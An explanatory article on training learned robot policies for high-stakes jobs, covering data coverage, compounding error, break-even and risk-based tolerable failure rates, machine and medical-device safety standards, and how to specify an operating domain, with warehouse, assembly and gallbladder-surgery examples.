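# Data coverage and failure costs in training robots for high-stakes settings

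## What a learned robot policy is and what its failures cost

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. For most robots now in use, engineers wrote that function by hand for a single job. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million and describe most deployed robots as single-purpose units for repetitive tasks such as spray-painting cars. A computer creates a learned policy by fitting it to recorded examples of the task. This allows robots to do work that nobody can write out as fixed steps because the objects or their positions vary. However, engineers cannot tell from inspecting the policy how the robot will behave in a situation that the recordings lack.

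### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task, including the observations and movements a policy can learn from. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes teleoperation, one of the most common ways to record a demonstration. A person uses controls to steer the robot through the task, such as pouring water from a pitcher into a glass, while a computer logs the robot's state and camera images. During training, the model receives the images and robot state for each moment in the recording and predicts the next action, often as a set of joint angles. The training program compares this prediction with what the person did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

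Training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations is called imitation learning, and this plain form of it is called behavior cloning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual objective, which is to find the policy π that minimizes the average of −log π(a | h, g) over all demonstrations. Here h is what the robot has sensed so far, g is the task and a is the action the person took. The average is small when the policy gives a high probability to the person's actions, and it does not measure whether the water ended up in the glass.

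People do the same task in different ways, and a policy that outputs a single best guess can fail by averaging them. If half the demonstrators go left around an obstacle and half go right, the average path runs into the obstacle. Generative policies avoid this by learning a probability distribution over movements and drawing one from it. They can also output a chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot can carry out the first few actions, take in new observations and compute the next chunk, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes.

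Robot demonstrations are scarce. Language model developers could use existing text, about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) for GPT-3, but Potter notes that no comparable public stock of robot recordings exists. Teleoperation occupies both a robot and a person throughout, and as he understands it, only a fraction of the resulting data is useful for training.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is partly a response to that scarcity. It is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a model already trained on internet images and text, train it on recordings from many tasks and machines, and then adapt it to a particular job with a smaller set of demonstrations. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) profiles a company whose π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms. The model had trained on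 those arms only for other tasks, and had learned to fold only on much smaller hobby-grade hardware.

The company reported that result itself, and folding shirts is a low-stakes task. Agia (2026), in the Stanford thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, is more cautious about VLAs in general. They remain highly sensitive to an object's shape, position and appearance, as well as to lighting, the wording of the instruction and irrelevant features of the scene, and designers may be unable to foresee the resulting failures.

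### How a small error grows

A robot's gripper may close slightly off-center on a box, leaving the box hanging at a tilt. If the demonstrators always gripped squarely, no recording shows a tilted box, so the policy computes its next action from images unlike any in its training data. That action is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong move tilts the box further. Roboticists call this compounding error. *Physical AI* also uses the example of a misaligned grasp, and concludes that a policy can match the recorded actions closely and still fail when it controls the robot.

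Suppose a policy makes a wrong move on average once in 1,000 steps. If the mistakes were independent and the robot could correct none of them, a run of 1,000 steps would succeed about 37% of the time. Real runs can go better, if the policy can recover, or worse, because one mistake makes the next more likely. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a contest on long household tasks, reports runs of thousands of steps and training data made up only of successes, so the winning policy had no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

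How often a learned policy fails depends heavily on its type. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain behavior cloning that predicts one action at a time succeeded in 0.5% of runs, averaged over 51 manipulation tasks, and five modified versions succeeded in 0.8% to 9.8%. These are weak baselines, which the paper reports to explain why it focuses on policies that predict sequences of actions.

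Researchers disagree somewhat on why chunks help. The common explanation, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) sets out, is that a robot carrying out several actions per prediction makes fewer decisions in a run and so has fewer chances to drift. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that chunks help mainly because the policy predicts the later actions from an earlier observation, when the robot had drifted less and the scene was more familiar to the policy. Under either explanation, chunking has the drawback that a robot halfway through a chunk is acting on old information.

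### Coverage and distribution shift

A robot's operating domain is the stated range of objects, places, people and conditions in which it is allowed to work. Coverage is how well the training data represent the situations the robot will meet in that domain, including those its own errors create. For example, a warehouse could record every type of box it ships and still have poor coverage if no recording starts with a box hanging at a tilt after a bad grip.

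Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use. It can come from changes in the world or from the policy's own actions, and one often leads to the other. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026) studies policies that were trained on stationary objects and then had to handle moving ones. The gripper comes down where the object was when the policy last computed a chunk of actions. The next camera image shows the gripper closing on nothing and the object off to the side, which is even less like the training data.

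Data coverage is a matter of degree. Agia argues that a policy is reliable only where its experience is dense enough, and that a change too slight for people to notice can push it out of that region. More data will not fix every error. In the household contest, a robot holding a radio looked exactly the same at the start of a task as at the end, so the right action depended on memory, and extra images would not have resolved the ambiguity.

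### Task failures and harmful failures

Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Whether 100 mistakes a day is too many depends on the kind of mistake. A task failure is a run that does not reach its goal, whether or not it does damage. A harmful failure is a run that injures someone or causes damage that is hard to undo. If a robot fits a part correctly but bruises a worker on the way, a tester who counts only finished parts would record the run as a success.

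How quickly a failure must be caught is separate from how much harm it does. Agia distinguishes erratic behavior, where the robot may collide with its surroundings and a monitor must catch it quickly, from stalling or drifting, which needs no immediate intervention. Three jobs show how widely urgency and harm can diverge.

**Packing boxes in a warehouse.** The robot picks items from a bin and places them in a shipping box, with nobody in reach of its arm. It can miss an item, drop it, pick up two or crush the box. Another attempt or a replacement from stock can fix nearly all of these errors. Getting stuck is also a mild failure, because the robot can stop and wait, so nobody has to respond quickly. The warehouse operator bears most of the loss, though a customer may get a late parcel. Nomagic, a Warsaw firm, has a VLA running in live warehouses. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse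 robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the firm's claim that the model roughly halved the rate at which its robots stall and need human help.

**Fitting a part on an assembly line beside a worker.** The part can jam or sit crooked, and someone reseats or scraps it, unless the fault goes unnoticed and the product ships with it. The arm can also strike the worker or trap a hand, and that injury may be permanent. A worker close enough to press a stop button can deal with a jam, but a blow may land before anyone can react. The manufacturer pays for scrap and a halted line, but the worker has to live with the injury, even if compensated.

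The nearest real case involves a simpler job. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with 96% success. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000, which would be much stronger evidence. The rate also doesn't distinguish dropped brackets from worse failures.

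**Clipping and cutting a duct during gallbladder removal.** The gallbladder is a small sac that stores bile, and surgeons usually remove it through keyhole incisions. A narrow tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The surgeon closes the cystic duct with clips and cuts between them. The feared mistake is clipping or cutting the common bile duct instead. *Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* identifies misreading the patient's anatomy as the most important cause. A policy could make the same mistake, even with steady movements, if the patient's ducts were arranged in a way that rarely appeared in its training recordings.

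Surgeons rarely injure the bile duct. *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, which pools published studies, reports injuries of any kind in 0.32–0.52% of operations and major injuries in 0.28%. A later study, *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system*, cites a 2018 analysis in which the rate had fallen to 0.22%.

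When a bile duct injury does happen, it is hard to reverse. *Current Scenario of Postcholecystectomy Bile Leak and Bile Duct Injury* describes an earlier series from a hospital in Nepal, in which 83 of 92 patients with a major injury needed an operation to join the bile duct to the bowel, and 3.3% died of the injury. A supervising surgeon can step in only before the blades close, and may not realize anything is wrong. Schmidt, Ezer and Antal (1997), in *Bile Duct Injuries in Connection With 2500 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies*, counted 17 duct injuries, many of which the surgeons did not detect during the operation. That was early in the technique's history, but those surgeons were holding the instruments themselves.

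The patient bears the harm, and the share of the financial loss that falls on the hospital or its insurer varies by country. *Biliary Complications Postlaparoscopic Cholecystectomy* summarizes a review of British National Health Service claims after this operation, in which bile duct injury accounted for 41% of the total. Such claims succeeded 86% of the time in the British review, compared with 18% in a Dutch report and 8% in an American one.

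A success rate alone is of little use for a job like this. Suppose a policy completed the clipping and cutting in 96% of operations, and one in ten of its failures was a major duct injury. It would injure 0.4% of patients, more than surgeons do. If it failed only by halting before cutting the duct, the same 96% might be acceptable, since a surgeon could take over.

### The claim to be examined

The three jobs suggest that, in general, a policy needs more data coverage when its failures are more serious, and that the risk of serious failure also makes the most useful data the hardest to collect.

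Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a loop that the company's partners in many industries converged on. Developers record people doing a task, train a model on the recordings, run it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. When a warehouse robot fails at packing, it can try again, and developers learn which recording was missing. In gallbladder surgery, the testing step would mean letting an unfinished policy cut a patient's duct. Recordings of ordinary operations don't supply enough examples of failure and recovery. At a rate of 0.28%, 1,000 of them would contain about three major injuries, and no surgeon would deliberately endanger a patient to demonstrate how to recover.

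There are reasons to doubt the claim. A team can narrow the operating domain so that the policy needs less coverage, however serious a failure would be. Where stopping is safe, a robot that reliably stops in time needs little data on the situations it would have met by continuing. A VLA might also carry skills from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones, though the folding result is only weak evidence of this, since it involved one skill moved between machines and no danger. Agia raises a different problem, which is that a deployed robot will eventually meet a situation in which it errs, whatever the scale and diversity of its training data. If that is right, coverage alone is never enough where a single error is irreversible.

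### Where learned robots stood in late 2026

By then, learned policies were in commercial use in warehouses and on trial in car plants, but their use in surgery was still mostly research. We would expect that order if the claim were true, but lighter regulation and bigger markets could also have produced it.

Even in warehouses, many plans were conditional. Robotics & Automation News reported in November that the logistics company GXO aimed to deploy up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years, subject to successful trials (*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). In car manufacturing, BMW Group describes its work with robots capable of learning as pilot projects, and the Mercedes-Benz trial was a proof of concept.

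On November 10, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model behind that trial as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. It improved quickly but unevenly over the earlier model. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Published percentages, even patchy ones, are better evidence than videos. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demo may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet handle.

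Dina (2026) reported in October that Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise funding at a valuation of about $20bn, though it had no revenue yet. The company wrote the same month that robotic surgery and warehouse automation would each require "an entire company".

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (May 2026) describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of general-purpose imitation learning for a robot that assists a surgeon in open operations. It concludes that such assistance is feasible. The task was suture following, in which the robot manages the thread while the surgeon sews.

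## Turning the cost of a failure into a tolerable failure rate

The same success rate can be acceptable in one job and dangerous in another, so a team needs a tolerable failure rate for each job. This is the highest frequency of a given failure at which using the robot is still acceptable. The simplest way to set it is to treat each failure as an expense.

### The break-even rule

Suppose each run brings a benefit b, each failure costs C, and a fraction p of runs fail. The average gain per run is then b − pC. This is positive only if p is below b/C, the break-even failure rate. The table applies the rule to the three jobs, using invented figures.

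| Job | Benefit per run (b) | Cost per failure (C) | Break-even rate (b/C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a box | $1 | $5 | 20% |
| Fitting a part beside a worker | $4 | $2,000 | 0.2% |
| Clipping and cutting a duct | $500 | $1,000,000 | 0.05% |

The benefit of a run is 500 times higher in surgery than in packing, but the cost of a failure is 200,000 times higher, so the break-even failure rate is 400 times lower.

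The rule assumes that a failed run still brings its benefit. If it doesn't, the limit becomes b/(b + C), which lowers the packing figure from 20% to about 17% and barely changes the other two. When failures differ in kind, each kind needs its own rate and cost, and the total of each rate multiplied by its cost must stay below b. A single average can mislead because the $2,000 for assembly could come from 100 failures at about $2,000 each, or from 99 jams at $20 each and one crushed hand at about $198,000.

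### Why break-even is too lax for injuries

A surgeon would cut the duct if the robot did not, so the $500 is the saving over an ordinary operation, and the 0.05% covers only injuries beyond those surgeons already cause. Over 10,000 operations, a robot at this limit would save the hospital $5 million and injure five more patients, at a cost of $1 million each. Under the rule, the savings and costs cancel out, although the savings go to the hospital rather than to the injured patients.

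The limit becomes looser still if the hospital counts only its own costs. Suppose it paid for only 8% of injuries, the success rate of legal claims in the American review mentioned earlier. An injury would then cost the hospital $80,000 on average, and its break-even rate would rise from 0.05% to about 0.6%. Consent also matters. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, notes that people judge a risk partly by whether exposure to it seems involuntary or avoidable. A worker whose employer installs a robot at the next station may have had little say in the decision.

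Average cost also doesn't distinguish rare disasters from frequent small losses. In an invented example, assembly policy A spoils one part in 100, at a cost of $200 each. Policy B fails once in 100,000 runs, but that failure crushes a hand, at a cost of $200,000. Both cost $2 per run on average, so the break-even rule ranks them equally.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, can separate them. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) explains it as the average cost of the worst runs, where the user chooses how many runs count as the worst. If the user chooses the worst 0.1%, policy A's CVaR is $200, because every run in that group costs $200. For policy B, the worst 100 of every 100,000 runs include the one injury and 99 runs that cost nothing, so its CVaR is $2,000. A related measure, value at risk, is only the cost at the edge of the worst group. It is $200 for policy A and zero for policy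 B, so it wrongly ranks policy B as less risky.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* tests risk measures against six axioms. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) satisfies all six, but value at risk does not. The paper also criticizes a popular measure that adds a penalty for variance to the average cost. Suppose one controller costs either $0 or $10 with equal chance, and another always costs $11. With a penalty weight of one, the first scores 30 (an average of 5 plus a variance of 25) and the second scores 11. The robot would choose the second because its score is lower, even though it always costs more.

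CVaR also has a weakness, because its result depends on the tail size the user chooses. If the user averages over the worst 1% of runs, policies A and B both score $200, because the average combines one injury with 999 harmless runs. The tail has to be about as narrow as the harmful failure is rare, and developers have the least data on runs that rare. Judging policies by their worst case alone would avoid the need to choose a tail size, but the same standard would rule out every surgeon, since any of them could cut the wrong duct.

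### Comparing the robot with skilled people

Another approach requires that a policy injure people no more often than the skilled workers who do the job now. This avoids putting a dollar value on injuries, which would be harder to defend to a patient, but someone still has to decide how often those workers injure people.

Published rates of bile duct injury vary widely. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of keyhole gallbladder removal, reports major injuries in 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergencies. Including minor injuries raises these rates to 0.4% and 0.8%. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* collects studies whose rates differ more. One study of 572,223 British patients counted only injuries that needed reconstruction and found a rate of 0.09%. Another found major injuries in 3.28% of 183 New Zealand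 patients, all of whom had previously had a procedure to clear stones from the bile duct.

A fair comparison therefore needs the same definition of injury and the same mix of patients. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports a bile duct injury rate of 0.23% for ordinary keyhole surgery, with rates of 0.15% in low-risk, 0.21% in medium-risk and 0.33% in high-risk patients. If a hospital used a policy only on low-risk patients and judged it against the overall 0.23%, the policy could injure about 50% more patients than surgeons would and still pass.

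The choice of surgeons matters too. In robotic-assisted surgery, a surgeon controls the instruments from a console, without a learned policy. The same study found an injury rate of 0.72% for these operations. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found nearly the same gap in about a million US patients, with rates of 0.7% for robotic-assisted surgery and 0.2% for ordinary keyhole surgery. Inexperience probably explains much of the gap. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* reports that 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than 10 robotic-assisted operations, and that they would need 300 to 450 operations to match the injury rate of keyhole surgery. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* cites later series by experienced surgeons with major injury rates of 0.0–0.1%.

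The lower figure is the right baseline even for a developer building a robot, because the patient's alternative is usually an ordinary keyhole operation, not the robotic surgery behind the 0.72%. The baseline also needs updating as injury rates change. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites a rate of 0.69% for 1994–1999, before the fall to 0.22% mentioned earlier, so a policy that matched surgeons of the 1990s would have had about three times the injury rate of surgeons in the 2010s.

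Even a well-chosen average injury rate doesn't show how injuries cluster. By one estimate in *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a third to a half of surgeons in the United States and British Columbia have caused a major duct injury, typically one or two each. These injuries are spread over thousands of surgeons who trained separately. Copies of one robot policy would share the same weaknesses, so a change in equipment or patients could raise the injury rate in every hospital using it at once.

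### Rating each hazard

A robot can hurt people in several ways, and engineers can't tell from one overall failure rate which of them to fix. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, argue that a robot's reliability is evidence of safety only when it is explicitly linked to reducing some hazard. A hazard analysis supplies that link by listing the ways a machine could cause harm and setting a separate requirement for each.

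IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, describes the method in its guide to ISO 13849, a standard for the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe. Engineers first define the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse such as a worker defeating a guard. They then list the hazards in every phase of its life. Setup, teaching, cleaning and clearing faults get particular attention because they bring people close to the machine, and a learned robot may need a lot of teaching. Engineers rate each hazard as if nobody had yet added any protection, using three questions:

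- **Severity.** Is the likely injury slight and normally reversible, or is it irreversible or fatal?
- **Exposure.** Does someone enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there? If so, exposure is frequent.
- **Avoidability.** Could the person get out of the way? Engineers may count slow movement and free space, but not the control system, since it might be the thing that has failed.

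The answers lead to one of five performance levels, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Ratings that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Slight, seldom, avoidable |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Slight, and either frequent or hard to avoid |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | Slight, frequent and hard to avoid; or serious, seldom and avoidable |
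| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Serious, and either frequent or hard to avoid |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Serious, frequent and hard to avoid |

If the robot that fits parts beside a worker drops a small part on the worker's foot, the injury is slight and the worker can usually step back, but exposure is frequent, so the hazard rates b. If a technician enters once a shift to clear a jam and the arm restarts without warning, the injury could be serious and hard to avoid, but exposure is rare, so the hazard rates d. A fast arm that could strike a worker who reaches in every minute rates e. Slowing the arm enough for the worker to dodge it would lower the rating to d. A jammed part injures nobody, so the break-even rule is enough for jams.

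IFA adds that engineers may lower the requirement by one level if a hazardous event is unlikely, for instance because comparable machines have a good accident record. A new learned policy would rarely qualify because it has no such record.

The rating method is guidance. DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella body, notes that it applies unless a standard for the particular product already fixes the level. ISO 10218 does this for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition set level d for the safety systems of all industrial robots. The 2025 edition keeps d for most but allows b for robots whose moving arm weighs no more than 10 kg, pushes with no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm per second. ISO 13849 has also been revised since IFA's guide, and *Funktionale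 Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025) covers the current 2023 edition.

These levels apply to a safety function, such as stopping the arm when someone opens a door. A dangerous failure is one that would keep the function from working when needed. It can cause an injury only if a person is in harm's way at the time. At the highest failure rate allowed by level d, a robot running 6,000 hours a year would average one such failure about every 170 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would average six a year.

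No learned policy comes near these numbers. A policy that succeeds in 96% of one-minute runs fails 2.4 times an hour. Even if only one failure in 1,000 were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be 2,400 times too high for level d.

### Letting a simpler device carry the strict requirement

Factories can still use such a policy if something else keeps people safe. For example, the packing robot can work in a fenced cell with a switch on the door that cuts power to the arm. The arm then can't reach a person, whatever movement the policy commands. IFA's guide allows for this because engineers setting the level for one safety function may assume that independent measures, such as a mechanical guard, are working.

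Conventional parts can meet the strict requirement because they are simple and engineers have long records of how they wear out. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, whose parts do not depend on what the policy has learned. The part that detects the button press contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the controller contributes 5.0, and the two heavy-duty switches that cut the power contribute 1.45. The total is 7.35, which is below the maximum that level e allows.

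This leaves the packing policy with the break-even rate of 20%, but the two requirements are not entirely separate. If each failure brings a worker into the cell, a poor policy increases exposure. At one run a minute, a 20% failure rate means 12 visits an hour, well over the threshold of four. Exposure then counts as frequent, and a serious hazard that is hard to avoid moves from level d to level e. Exposure stays under the threshold only if fewer than about 7% of runs require someone to enter. The fence must also suit the hazard. A light curtain stops the machine when someone breaks a beam, but it offers no protection against objects the robot throws.

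A robot working beside a person has no fence around it, so safety depends more on monitored limits on speed, distance and force. The division still holds as long as stopping the robot makes it safe. Stopping usually makes a fixed arm safe, but it may not make a humanoid safe, because a walking robot falls over when it loses power.

Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety chain around a small humanoid, with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety-rated controller. Established methods can rate the chain up to the point where the controller sends the stop command. After that, the robot's own balancing policy has to stop it, and nobody has established how often that policy fails. When the researchers cut communications in four ways, three times each, the robot stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time without falling. Twelve successful stops are encouraging, but they are far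 too few to establish a failure rate per million hours. Engineers cannot simply make the robot stop faster, because an abrupt stop in mid-step can cause a fall.

Humanoid makers know about the problem. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci distinguishes being clever on average from being safe in the worst case. His company is adding safety-critical controls that work independently of the robot's AI.

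### When the task itself is the hazard

Cutting tissue is a harder case because no fence can separate the blade from the patient, and a disastrous cut may involve the same force, speed and position as a correct one. Conventional functions can still handle some hazards by capping the force, keeping the instruments inside a boundary or disabling the blade when the surgeon lifts a foot from a pedal. But they cannot distinguish the cystic duct from the common bile duct. That requires interpreting images of anatomy that varies between patients, and a device that did so would probably be another learned model with an unknown failure rate.

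The strict requirement therefore falls on the policy, the supervising surgeon or both. ISO 14971 offers a useful way to split it. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven (2022) explains that a manufacturer can divide this probability into two factors, P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the chance that it then leads to harm.

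Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy picks the wrong duct in 1% of operations and the surgeon misses one in ten of these errors. The injury rate would be 0.1%, less than half the 0.23% for ordinary keyhole surgery. However, the policy would probably err most often when the anatomy is confusing, which is also when surgeons misread it. If the surgeon missed half of the errors, the injury rate would be 0.5%, more than twice the rate for ordinary keyhole surgery. The benefit of having a surgeon check the policy therefore depends on the two making different mistakes.

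Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO 10218 excludes medical robots. Even if the industrial levels applied to surgery, they would not be much help. Level d would allow at most one dangerous failure per million one-hour operations, while surgeons injure the duct in about 2,300 per million. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts failures of a safety function and the second counts injuries, but a gap that large suggests that surgery needs a different kind of standard.

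ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to define objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". According to van Vroonhoven, top management must set a policy for those criteria that takes account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the concerns of the people affected. Many manufacturers plot severity against probability on a chart, though he warns that a chart is not enough by itself. He also advises against looking only at the most severe outcome, because a milder harm that happens much more often can be the bigger risk.

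ISO 14971 is stricter than the break-even rule, which lets a manufacturer stop improving a robot once its benefits exceed its costs. Under the standard, a manufacturer whose device poses an unacceptable risk must first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and then rely on warnings and training. It can weigh benefits against the remaining risk only if reducing that risk further is impracticable. For the duct, designing the hazard out might mean that the policy holds the tissue and the surgeon makes the cut.

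If the benefits still don't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. Restricting the use could mean excluding patients with inflamed or unusual anatomy, which would narrow the operating domain. Finally, the manufacturer has to judge all the remaining risks together, since several small risks can add up to a large one.

Developers who choose their own criteria may be tempted to wait until they have seen the test results. A team that has already measured an injury rate of 0.4%, for example, could pick a published human rate that makes 0.4% look good. In draft guidance on machine learning in medical devices, ISO (2026) recommends fixing a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development so that test results cannot influence them. These are separate from the criteria for acceptable risk, but the same reasoning applies to a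 tolerable injury rate.

The final version, which ISO (2026) published in June, does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. That seems to exclude VLAs built on language models, and perhaps other generative policies. Their developers still have to follow ISO 14971 where regulators expect it, but they have no guidance written for their kind of model.

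## Deciding what the training data must cover

A tolerable failure rate applies only within an operating domain, the set of conditions the robot will work in. A policy that meets its failure limit in one factory may fail far more often in another with different lighting, and a surgeon needs to know which patients a tested injury rate applies to. A team therefore has to write down the operating domain before it can decide what data to record.

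### Writing the operating domain as a list of factors

The usual way to decide what the data must cover is to list the factors that can vary and the values each may take. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) uses eight factors for an arm working at a table. Five change what the cameras see (table texture, lighting, camera position, distracting objects and background), and three change the geometry (table height, the object's position and the robot's starting position). A real job needs a longer list because people and worn parts vary too. The table gives an invented example list for the robot that fits parts beside a worker.

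| Factor | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Two types of housing, dry and undamaged | Any other part, or one with oil on it |
| Part position | In the tray, within 20 mm of its mark | Loose on the bench |
| Lighting | Ceiling lights on, blinds closed | Direct sunlight |
| People | One trained worker, with or without gloves | Visitors, or a second worker |
| Gripper | Pads with under 50,000 grips | Older pads |

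A person or a sensor must be able to check each row before a run starts, or the robot could leave its domain without anyone noticing. A counter can check the pads and a camera can check the tray. Surgical conditions are harder to check in advance. A scan can show that a gallbladder is inflamed, so a hospital can exclude that patient, but the surgeon may not see the layout of the ducts until the operation has begun. The developer then needs either demonstrations of unusual ducts or a policy that reliably stops the robot when they appear.

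### Why nobody can record every combination

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) that the number of possible conditions is the product of the numbers of values each factor can take. Eight factors with four values each give 65,536 combinations, and 50 demonstrations of each would come to about 3.3 million.

A more detailed description makes the problem far worse. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton counts the numbers needed to describe a mobile robot with two arms. The torso takes four (two for its place on the floor, one for its heading and one for its height), each hand takes six for position and orientation, and each gripper takes one. That makes 18, and every object in the scene adds six more. With ten values for each number, there are 10²⁴ combinations for one object and 10⁴⁸ for five. Collecting one demonstration of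 every one-object combination, at a million demonstrations a second, would take about 32 billion years.

Most of those combinations are useless, and policies can often handle conditions between the ones in their training data. But Paxton warns that in a space this large it is easy to miss a small but crucial region.

Zha and colleagues used a plan on real robots in which each demonstration changes only one factor from its normal setting. With three alternatives to the normal value of each of eight factors, this takes 25 settings instead of the 65,536 needed to cover every combination. The plan relies on the policy handling dim light and a high table together after seeing each separately. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) objects that real performance depends on many factors varying at once, and recommends recording in many real places instead. This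 objection matters more when failures are harmful, because the danger may come from a combination of factors, such as smoke on the camera lens during an operation on an unusual duct.

### Narrowing the task or widening the data

A team can narrow the domain until its demonstrations cover it, or keep a broad domain and record as much variety as it can. Paxton estimates that most useful work requires a success rate of 97–99.9% or higher, and argues that constraining the task is the easiest way to get there. Progress can still be slow. A Xiaomi robot that inserts a self-tapping nut took about four months to go from a 90.2% success rate to 98%.

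Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used simulation to measure the benefit of narrowing what the training data must cover in *The Curse of Precision*. They trained a robot arm to push a square peg into a hole and estimated the tightest clearance it could approach, however many demonstrations it had. The limit was 2.35 mm when the objects varied in position, orientation and size, and 1.00 mm when only their positions varied. On an assembly line, a fixture that holds every part at the same angle similarly removes variation, and it may cost less than thousands of extra demonstrations.

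Narrowing the range of conditions suits jobs where the operator controls the surroundings, as on that line, though the resulting data help little with the next task. Homes need wider coverage because nobody can fix their layout in advance. A surgical developer probably needs both approaches, since a hospital can choose its patients but cannot standardize the position of their ducts. However, a robot limited to low-risk patients would not treat those whose outcomes could improve most.

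Putting the robot to work and waiting for failures is a slow way to fill gaps in the training data. Physical Intelligence's loop, in which developers use failures to decide what to record next, works best early on. Paxton points out that useful failures become harder to find as a policy improves. At 99.9% success, 1,000 runs produce about one failure, and developers often need many recordings of a difficult case to fix it.

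### Measuring coverage

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from fixed recordings with no further trials, has a formal measure of coverage called the concentrability coefficient. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it for a policy π as the smallest number C that satisfies

d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C for every state s and action a.

Here d(s, a) is the share of policy π's steps in which it takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the same share for the recorded steps. Suppose a good packing policy spends 1% of its steps re-gripping tilted boxes, and such steps make up 0.01% of the recordings. The coefficient is then at least 100. If the recordings include no tilted boxes, the coefficient is infinite.

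The coefficient depends on the policy chosen. Theorists usually choose the best possible policy, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a coefficient near 1 then means the recordings are close to expert data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that imitating the expert may be enough in that case. However, because of compounding error, the same recordings can have a coefficient of 1 for the expert and infinity for the learned policy. Requiring good coverage for every possible policy would prevent this, but the data would have to include every action in every state, including cutting the wrong duct.

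A team can't calculate the coefficient exactly because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Approximations exist, but counting is simpler. A team can count the demonstrations for each value of each factor and flag any value with too few. Pal and colleagues count examples of whole conditions and add up the probability of the conditions with fewer than a chosen number. When they sorted 275 hospital admissions by main diagnosis, about 95% of the probability lay in diagnoses with fewer than five cases. The result depends on how finely the team divides the conditions. In recordings from motion sensors, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number of observed conditions from 14 to 78 and increased the under-covered share.

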